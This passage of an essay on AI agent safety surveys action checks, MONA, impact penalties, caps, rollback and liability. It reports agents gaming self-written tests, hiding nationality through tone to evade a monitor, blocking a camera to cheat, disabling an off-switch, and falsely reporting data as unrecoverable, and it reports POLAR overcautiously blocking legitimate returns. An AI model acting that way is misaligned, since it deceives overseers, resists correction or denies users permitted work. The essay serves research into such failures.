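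*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that predicts the effects of an action before an agent carries it out on a computer. For example, an agent might change the computer's own version of Python, a programming language, to get one project running. The project works, so the change looks harmless, but other programs that relied on the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the whole system. SafePred gives a language model the screen contents, the proposed action, the task, the current plan and a list of safety policies. The model describes the immediate result and the likely long-term effect, and lists any policies the action would violate. If every option looks too risky, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its plan. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6 percent on two tests, and task performance up to 21.4 percent better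 than with checks limited to the present moment.

A broader test gave less encouraging results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could consult a prediction, and agents whose eligible actions all had to pass a prediction-based check. The table compares the first and third groups.

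| Model | Safety score on digital tasks (out of 100) | Household tasks completed with confirmed safety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The compulsory check made all four models safer on the digital tasks but only one of them safer in the simulated household. With the check, the models also processed about six times as much text on the digital tasks and three times as much on the household ones. Optional predictions did little good. On the digital tasks, agents that consulted one changed their action about nine times in ten, but safety improved in at most 20 percent of the cases the researchers assessed.

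The predictions became less reliable for outcomes further in the future. They could also have high overall accuracy while missing many risky actions. If 5 percent of actions are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95 percent accurate. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gain remained, so part of the benefit may come simply from making the agent reconsider.

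These predictors were general language models, whereas the agent Silver and Sutton propose would keep correcting its world model from experience. That should help with common, recoverable mistakes. But to learn about a rare and permanent mistake from experience, the agent would have to go through the event that the check is meant to prevent.

### Blocking actions that have no undo

A separate program can check actions without predicting how people will feel about them. *POLAR* checks only whether the available tools could reverse the action, which is a narrower test than SafePred's. Like the scale in Reversibility Classes, it relies on ratings that people prepare in advance. For each tool that changes something, an expert records how to undo the effect, and the program turns this record into a score.

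| How the effect can be undone | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| Another tool reverses it while a condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for it at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up or has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here w is the expert's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks up the current state of the database, searches for a sequence of undo steps, and scores the sequence by its weakest step. If the score is below 0.80 or there is no complete sequence, POLAR replaces the agent's action with a refusal. For example, an action with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and goes through. If the plan includes a step that nobody can undo, the whole plan scores 0.

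Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with six models and 150 attempts per model in each setting. POLAR raised the average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks. But gpt-oss-120B's score fell by 0.24 on the shop tasks, and Qwen3.5-27B, which had the highest score on the airline tasks without POLAR, scored lower with it in all three settings.

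The main difficulty is that an action can be irreversible and still be what the user asked for, and POLAR doesn't account for that. In the shop results, it blocked gpt-oss-120B 150 times from returning delivered goods, which is a normal customer request. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user for confirmation, but their surviving records don't reliably show how well it worked.

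The search for an undo sequence may not have helped even on the airline tasks. When the researchers limited POLAR to recognising exact reversals, it blocked nearly every change, because the airline's tools had none. Task scores still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. The weaker models may have been making so many bad changes that blocking nearly all changes was an improvement. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so the tests don't measure how much damage POLAR prevented.

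Developers can also try to train this knowledge into the agent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tests this on small models. In unfamiliar tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions learned to ask.

### Approval without looking at the result

A person who understands the purpose of an action can allow a legitimate return and refuse a dangerous deletion. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, use such judgements to train agents. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, who may be a person or a model, rates how useful each step seems for the future, without observing what it led to. An ordinary agent learns to maximise

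r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

while a MONA agent learns to maximise only

r₁ + a₁,

where r₁ is the immediate reward and a₁ is the overseer's approval of the present step. The foresight comes from the overseer. The agent gains nothing by setting up a reward that will arrive later, so training gives it no reason to follow a long plan that the overseer would not endorse. For the same reason, it has little to gain from preventing a correction two months away. The approval is a training signal, however, and does not hold back an action by itself. If the training takes place in the real world, somebody still has to answer before the agent acts.

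The researchers ran three experiments, giving the ordinary agents and the MONA agents the same feedback. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its bad programs passed. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary agent, unlike the MONA agent, learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten version, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

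The third experiment used a small grid in which the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in more than one. Each box earned 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01. Doing the task as intended in 10 steps would earn 0.90, while cheating in 25 steps would earn 1.75. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the published rates for agents based on neural networks. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

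These overseers had good information by design. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a model that had learned to approve from examples, the best version still never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. He also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

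MONA conflicts with the case for grounded rewards. Silver and Sutton reject human prejudgement because the rater never sees the consequences of an action, but MONA is safer because its overseer doesn't see them. Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval based on outcomes, by letting a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and using the result as the approval score. The agent went back to encoding nationality because doing so improved the result.

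The drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. The paper's example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in 2016 and top Go players took for a blunder before recognising it as brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn to play it. Silver worked on AlphaGo, so he would understandably regard this as a serious loss. But the rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward may be wrong, a strange plan with a high score could be very good or very harmful. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, since they think the risks are still limited and developers can usually detect and patch bad behaviour.

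The trade-off depends on whether people can undo a decision, so a developer could let measured results guide the reversible decisions and require approval in advance for the rest. An agent might then look for harmful plans in which every step seems reversible. MONA also can't prevent a single harmful step that the overseer likes, and the mentor theorems have the same limit.

### Penalising lost options

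The reward itself can discourage irreversible actions without anyone judging each step. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, described the problem with correcting rewards six years before Silver and Sutton's chapter. If a badly chosen reward leads a factory robot to break expensive equipment, the designers can correct the reward immediately, but the equipment is still broken, and the robot can no longer achieve the correct goal if that goal requires the equipment.

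Their solution gives the agent a set of extra goals, which may be random, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

R′ = R − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(nothing).

R is the ordinary reward, Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could earn in future under extra goal i, "nothing" means not acting for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is based on the idea that an action which damages many unrelated goals will probably damage the correct one too, even if nobody knows yet which goal that is.

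Suppose a robot earns 1 point for carrying a box across a room by a short route that breaks a vase, and 0.9 for a longer route around it. It has two extra goals, displaying the vase and keeping the floor clear, and could earn 10 on each if it did nothing. Breaking the vase reduces these to 0 and 8, a total change of 12. The longer route changes each by 0.5, a total of 1. With λ at 0.67, the setting the researchers used by default, the robot's scores are

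- short route: 1 − 0.67 × 12/20 = 0.60;
- long route: 0.9 − 0.67 × 1/20 = 0.87.

The robot goes around the vase, although its ordinary reward never mentioned vases.

Krakovna and colleagues use a similar penalty, but theirs measures states that become unreachable instead of lost value. Both methods need a baseline for comparison, and the obvious ones cause odd behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the belt may put it back afterwards, since the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, as long as the comparison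 covers enough time to include delayed effects.

Turner and colleagues also penalise gains in ability, because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps more options than one that accepts it. The simplest version of their agent still disabled its off-switch in one test, because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. In their small test environments, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. But when λ, the weight on the penalty, was above 1, the agent never finished its task.

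Later researchers got the method to work in larger simulations but didn't solve its basic problems. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports fewer side effects and competitive rewards with a single extra goal learned from random exploration. The method worked poorly with more than two extra goals, for reasons that remained unclear, and could miss effects far from the agent. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans judged the early results promising but thought important challenges remained.

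*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) argues that the original method gives no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Its version raises λ after an observed loss and lowers it after safe actions, so that the long-run rate of losses settles at or below a chosen target. With a target of 1 percent, 10,000 actions could still include about 100 losses, which is acceptable for bad edits to a document but not for deaths. The agent again becomes more careful only after a loss.

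A narrower penalty is easier to apply. *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising specific actions that a program can recognise, such as running a destructive command. Agents that received only the penalty learned to do nothing and never succeeded. Agents that also received a reward for success, credit for following the rules and examples of good behaviour had a high success rate and almost no violations. But somebody has to list the forbidden actions, whereas the earlier penalties were meant to cover harms that nobody had listed.

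### Sandboxes, caps and trading halts

Limits on scale need less foresight, because they restrict the damage even from mistakes that no check predicted. A *sandbox* is a copy of the working environment that an agent can damage without affecting anyone. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A mistake like that wastes computing time in a sandbox, but on a live shopping site it could send customers the wrong orders for days.

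A sandbox can also give misleading results. *Sandman* (2026) describes a sandbox service that runs about 26,000 sandboxes for an average training run. Of 500 reference solutions to software problems, 15 passed or failed depending on the test conditions. For 11 of these, the result changed when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, a sensible safety measure that here altered the reward for identical code.

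Silver and Sutton want agents to learn in the world because, they write, earlier agents mastered games in simulation but never progressed to open-ended real problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) agrees that some real exploration will probably always be necessary, and gives the example of a quadcopter that experiments high above the ground, where somebody has time to take over. Live exploration can also be harmless if the stakes are low. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) reports that when developers restricted exploration to reasonable options, its effect on business results was indistinguishable from chance. *Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes an absolute ban on exploring extremely harmful acts. The agent should lose little by this, because such acts are very unlikely to be the best choice, but the ban only works for acts that the agent can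 recognise as extremely harmful.

A spending cap works even if nobody understands what is going wrong. The accounting agent that made 15,000 paid requests would have stopped after about 150 if its owner had set a $500 limit. At Knight Capital, unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account's $2 million limit could have stopped the trading almost at once if Knight had connected it to the order system. Caps have to cover total spending, because a company that runs 1,000 agents with a $500 limit each can still lose $500,000. A spending cap also cannot stop an agent from deleting a database if the command to do so is free.

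Stock exchanges use automatic halts for a similar purpose. For most of the trading day, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 index stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it again. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The halt gives people time to find out what is happening, which Knight's staff badly needed. But it starts only after prices have fallen, and a fault at one firm may ruin that firm without moving the index enough to trigger a halt. An agent's operator could set a much more sensitive trigger, such as one that pauses the agent after 20 deletions in a minute. This would have cut short a mass deletion of files, but it would not have prevented the single command that removed PocketOS's data.

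### Staged release

Staged release combines advance approval with a limit on scale. Suppose a state pilot lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

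The early approvals protect patients and produce evidence about the error rate. By the rule of three, if the physician finds no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as about 0.6 percent. These rates would be alarming for a dangerous drug, but the short list limits the harm an error could do. Isotretinoin, which patients with severe acne take by mouth, can cause serious birth defects, and a physician who reviewed that prescription a week later might be too late to prevent them.

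For slow harms, each stage needs a minimum duration as well as a number of patients. Suppose the system treats 50 people a week and a side effect takes three months to appear. The system would reach its 500th patient after ten weeks, before anyone could have reported the side effect. The physician might still foresee it, but the pilot would have moved to its lightest checks without any evidence of it from patients.

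### What checking costs

Approval is worthwhile only if the reviewer pays attention. If p is the chance that an action is harmful, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss and k the cost of the check, including any delay, a check is worth making when

p × c × L > k.

Suppose one irreversible action in 1,000 would do $20,000 of damage, and each check costs $2 of somebody's time. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of harmful actions saves an average of $18 per check. One who clicks "approve" out of habit and catches 5 percent saves only $1, less than the check costs. Someone who handles 50 requests a day would see a harmful one about once in 20 working days, so they would have very little reason to stay alert. Experienced Claude Code users already approve fewer steps individually. Asking only about the most serious actions should save time and make people more attentive, but it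 depends on ratings of seriousness, which are least reliable for actions in the middle of the scale.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more fundamental argument against caution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", a policy that forbids people to try anything until they can show it is safe. People discover much of what makes them safer by trying things, so this policy prevents improvements as well as accidents. An activity can also be both dangerous and protective. Jogging raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but can lower it over a lifetime, so a regulator who counted only deaths during runs might ban something that saves lives. Wildavsky generally preferred resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected harm and recover from it, to trying to anticipate every danger.

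The arrhythmia trial is good evidence for this view, even though it caused irreversible harm. Without the trial, doctors would probably have gone on giving flecainide to heart attack survivors. An ethics board that demanded proof of safety first would have protected the people in the trial but left other heart attack survivors exposed to the drug.

Wildavsky's argument has less force when an irreversible error destroys the means of recovering from it, or spreads too far before anyone learns from it. The trial avoided this because it exposed a limited number of people and stopped when the danger became clear. An agent that gave the same drug to ten million users at once would do the harm before it learned of the danger. Wildavsky's argument is also about the safety of a whole society, which can benefit from a trial that kills some of its participants. Patients can at least refuse to join a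 drug trial, but people who live downstream of a factory run by an experimental agent can't opt out of the experiment and may not know about it.

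## Repair after the damage

Correcting an agent's reward changes what it does next but doesn't repair the damage it has already done. When the gym chain's developer corrects the reward, the agent stops charging people who have left, but somebody still has to refund the $62,000 it has already taken from them. OpenAI improved later conversations by returning to an earlier version of GPT-4o, but this did nothing for users who had already acted on bad advice.

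A reward that measures the damage, and not just the harmful act, can give an agent a reason to make repairs. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's file. A one-time penalty of 10 points gives it no reason to restore the file, but a penalty of 1 point for every day the customer is without the file gives it a reason to restore it quickly. This works only if a copy exists and somebody has noticed that the file is missing.

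### How software undoes an action

Suppose an agent arranges a trip to see a client. It adds the trip to a shared planning file, pays $400 for a hotel that charges $40 for cancellations, and emails the client to confirm a meeting on Tuesday. It then finds that every flight is full.

| Action | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the planning file | Restore the saved version | Nothing, if nobody has used or edited the file since |
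| Paid for the hotel | Cancel and collect the refund | The $40 fee |
| Emailed the client | Send a correction | The client has read the first email and may have turned down another meeting |

Restoring the file relies on a *checkpoint*, a copy of the earlier state. Databases can group several changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. If a bank's database takes money out of one account and then fails to add it to another, it cancels the withdrawal. A transaction can only undo changes inside the database. For the hotel and the email, the agent needs a *compensating action*, a new action that makes up for the first as far as possible.

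Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed this last idea for databases in 1987. *POLAR* describes two systems that apply similar methods to AI agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans a job, and STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions so it can reverse them. Such systems usually work backwards from the latest action, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the agent restored the planning file first, it might lose the booking number it needs to cancel the hotel.

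Holding the email back is easier than repairing the damage after it is sent. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for a similar trip. The software makes reservations immediately, since it can cancel them, but puts the confirmation email in a queue. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the reservations and discards the email. In a test, it released all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not have.

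Mohammadi and colleagues also gave each tool call in a simulated online shop a 30 percent chance of failing. With their software, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind. It completed 16 with a method that restored it from checkpoints, and at most two with each of six other methods. But restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's memory of the job, and can't undo an email it has already sent.

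The queue works only if somebody has correctly labelled email as irreversible. It protects only against problems that appear before the job is finished. If every booking succeeds but the agent has given the client the wrong date, the software still sends the email.

A user who notices a mistake while the agent is still working can save much more. Zhai and colleagues tested a method that finds the first action that conflicts with the user's new instruction, returns to just before it, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs of simulated tasks with 12 to 15 steps, the results were about as good as starting over, and the agent threw away about a fifteenth as much completed work.

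When a mistake comes to light weeks later, someone first has to find everything that needs repair. Suppose an agent stores a wrong exchange rate and uses it in 140 of the 5,000 invoices it sends that month. Correcting the rate fixes the next invoice, but the company must also find the 140 customers it billed incorrectly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. The company could then look up the affected invoices instead of checking all 5,000. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back an action.

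### When a repair causes a second charge

An agent can do more damage when it tries to fix a problem without knowing what has already happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent renewing a subscription for $1,200. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error, tries again, and charges the customer twice.

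An ordinary test of such an agent would mix up two abilities, doing the job and recovering when something goes wrong. Sah and colleagues therefore ran every task twice under the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault, and measured

P(success with the fault | success without it).

This is the chance that the agent recovers, counting only tasks it could otherwise do. The main experiment had 2,880 such pairs, covering 12 jobs and two small Llama models. The fault was always a lost confirmation. Without the fault, the agents succeeded 83.5 percent of the time. With it, they recovered on 46.7 percent of the tasks they could otherwise do, so they succeeded on 39 percent of all tasks (0.835 × 0.467).

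Newer commercial models did not do better. When it simply retried after an error, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 81 percent of normal runs but recovered in only 21 percent of the cases that counted. It duplicated an action in 66 percent of all runs with a fault.

Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. The table shows how often two commercial models recovered on four multi-step jobs when they retried immediately and when they first checked what had happened.

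| When the fault occurred | Tried again immediately | Checked first |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything changed | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Checking first helped a lot when the change was complete, because the agent could see that it had nothing left to do. Half-finished changes were much harder to repair. In one job, Git left behind a lock file that blocked every later attempt, and finding the file didn't help without an allowed way to remove it.

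In the most effective remedy, the agent attached a code to each request, and the server ignored any repeat with the same code. When all 12 jobs had this protection, the commercial models recovered 97 percent of the time and never duplicated an action. When only some of the servers recognised the codes, they recovered 33 percent of the time. An agent's developer can add the codes, but only the payment company can make its server check them.

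Sah and colleagues used simulated services and introduced one technical fault at a time. They left checkpoints out of the comparison partly because nobody can save and restore the state of an outside payment company. The agents in these tests had the right goal and received an error message when something went wrong. An agent with a bad reward may receive no error, because the harmful action counts as a success under that reward.

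### What people want from a repair

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, study harm of a broader kind, including leaked personal data and malicious software. They define recovery as moving a computer from a harmful state to a safe one in the way that people prefer:

π* = arg max E[R(τ)], where the final state must be safe.

Here τ is the sequence of repair steps, R measures how much people like that sequence, and π* is the best way of choosing the steps. In one example, an agent installs an update from a software company's official server without knowing that attackers control it. The update makes the computer join an attack on other machines. The agent could disconnect the computer, which is quick, or erase the disk and reinstall everything, which is slower but more thorough.

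The researchers collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of written repair plans. Raters scored each plan from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and chose the one they would want if the harm had happened to them. With the other scores held equal, an extra point for speed raised the odds that a rater would choose a plan by about 29 percent, an extra point for focus on the main problem raised them by about 28 percent, and an extra point for thoroughness lowered them by about 27 percent. The likelihood of success had no clear effect.

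The raters often disagreed. For the 130 pairs of plans that two people judged, agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each plan in a pair was equally likely to be chosen, they agreed about 57 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. One rater objected that a plan "only stops the harm in progress" and didn't address the damage already done, while another preferred a plan because it stopped further damage immediately. A repair system trained on average preferences might therefore satisfy most people by acting quickly and still leave some victims with much of their loss.

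Li and colleagues then built BackBench, a set of 50 repair tasks on a simulated desktop computer. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel and has to delete the message, check who still has access, and share the file in the right place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten plans for each task, and a small model trained on the 1,130 comparisons picked one. People who watched recordings of the results preferred this system to Claude alone about 67 percent of the time.

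This shows that choosing among plans helps, but a preference doesn't measure how much of the harm the agent repaired. Raters might prefer the faster of two agents that both deleted the message, even if colleagues had already read it. When nothing can be restored, the study's automated judge is instructed to count it as a good result if the agent records the loss and tells the user clearly. That requires an accurate account of the damage, which Replit's agent failed to give when it wrongly said that its user's data couldn't be recovered.

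The study also assumes that a separate system has already detected the harm, so the repair agent is told at the start what went wrong. The experiment therefore leaves out detection, which is often the longest part of the correction lag. In the malicious update example, every step looked safe to the agent, so it would have had no reason to start a repair. Li and colleagues accept that some damage is permanent, and warn that repair tools could make developers less willing to invest in prevention.

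### A rollback step in two small simulations

Ideally, an agent would learn from a mistake and the damage would be undone. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) achieves this in two simple simulations. In one, an agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. In the other, a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, losing 10 points whenever it tries to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. If a move turns out much worse than the agent expected, the program lowers the agent's estimate of that move and returns the agent to where it was before the move.

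| Average per run, over 100,000 runs | Ordinary agent | Agent with rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from the cliff | 2.209 | 0.0037 |
| Illegal taxi actions | 110.2 | 0.069 |
| Rollbacks in the taxi simulation | None | 111.5 |

Failures fell by more than 99 percent in both simulations. But the taxi agent needed about as many rollbacks as the ordinary agent had illegal actions, so it probably kept attempting illegal actions that the program then cancelled. The scores overstate the improvement to expect outside a simulation. The taxi agent's average score rose from −1,653 to −567, which matches the published counts if cancelled moves carry no penalty. With the normal 10-point penalty for an illegal action applied to each cancelled move, the score would have been about −1,682, slightly worse than without rollback.

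Nearly all of the benefit came from rollback. The researchers also tried penalising moves that the agent had rarely been able to reverse. Without rollback, this penalty made the results slightly worse, because the agent treated some harmless moves as dangerous.

Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a safe earlier state to return to, which can be hard to provide in real systems. A simulator only has to reset the agent's position on a grid, but a doctor cannot return a patient to the moment before a drug stopped their heart. The simulated agent also learned of each mistake immediately. If the penalty for falling off the cliff arrived 60 days later, the program would have to undo everything that happened in between. The method is most promising in a sandbox, where somebody can save the whole environment and bad results show up quickly.

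### Who has to pay

When nobody can repair the damage, the remaining remedy is usually money. A legal claim is even slower than a complaint, but the prospect of being sued can influence a developer before anything goes wrong. A company that expects to pay compensation for kidney failures caused by its health assistant has a reason to test for that risk before release. The strength of this incentive depends on which harms the law covers and what victims can prove.

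The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, it also makes defects easier to prove, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Victims can claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount, according to Inside Privacy. Member states must write the directive into their own laws, and Baird (2026) counted only three that had finished by September.

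The protection is weaker for financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for lost money, and reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A user whose kidneys fail after bad advice might therefore have a claim under the directive, but one whose agent sends their savings to a stranger would need another legal basis.

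Older products stay under the old liability rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. An agent that keeps learning and changes every few hours could come under the new rules without a new release, depending on what courts consider substantial.

The European Commission also proposed liability rules specifically for AI but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want them back, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act is enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested making companies liable if their models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes harm during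 testing as a particular concern because it can happen before there is a commercial product.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that courts have no established rules for failures by autonomous agents and describes two approaches legal scholars have suggested. One would hold developers liable for defective design. The other, unjust enrichment, would make a company give up profits it gained unfairly at others' expense. The second would suit the gym chain, which could be made to return the fees its agent wrongly collected.

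Rare harms are still hard to prove. In the earlier example, an agent's advice raised the number of heart attacks from 10 to 11 per 10,000 users a year, so one in 11 of the users who had a heart attack had it because of the advice. If a court required each of them to show that the advice had more likely than not caused the heart attack, all of them would probably lose, since the chance is only 9 percent. With 10 million users, the advice would cause 1,000 heart attacks a year, and the developer might not have to pay any damages.

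### When the damages exceed the firm's money

A firm that owes more than it can pay cannot fully compensate its victims, as in the earlier example of misdirected payments, and it has less reason to prevent the harm. Economists call such a firm *judgment-proof*.

Suppose a startup with $10 million has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $200 million of damage. A safeguard that costs $300,000 a year would halve that chance. It would reduce the expected damage by

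0.005 × $200 million = $1 million a year,

so it is well worth buying. But the startup can't lose more than $10 million, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only

0.005 × $10 million = $50,000 a year.

A startup that cared only about its own costs would not buy it. An experiential agent rewarded for the firm's profit would also disregard most of the harm, since the firm's accounts would record a $200 million disaster as a $10 million loss.

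Compulsory insurance can restore the startup's incentive to buy the safeguard before anyone complains. If the startup must insure the whole $200 million and the premium equals the expected damage, it pays $2 million a year without the safeguard and $1 million with it, so buying the safeguard saves a net $700,000 a year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the insurance must be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm gains little by insuring against damages it could never pay. It also cites strong evidence of this problem from environmental liability, and evidence that compulsory insurance can improve results there.

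The method works only if the insurer can tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. If everyone pays the same premium, the safeguard saves the startup nothing. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance on its own can encourage carelessness, and argues for tying liability to checks on how the agent operates. Insurers already sell cover for AI, but they have few past incidents to base prices on. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from records of what agents do, where companies use them, and how much their customers could lose.

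Shared models make insurance harder to price. An insurer can usually count on most of its customers not having an accident in the same week. If 1,000 companies use the same model, one bad update could make all of them claim at once. The insurer might then run out of money, unless it had large reserves or the government covered the rest.

Making an AI system itself legally responsible for harm would probably make compensation for victims less certain. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims could be left suing an AI with no assets while the people and companies that profit from it escape liability. Compulsory insurance could reduce that danger, but somebody would still have to pay the premiums.

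Liability can delay the discovery of harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that after an incident, companies and insurers sometimes call in lawyers instead of safety engineers, and hide what they find so that nobody can use it as evidence of negligence. Other developers may then repeat a mistake that somebody has already investigated. The paper recommends disclosure requirements and a government database where companies could report incidents anonymously.
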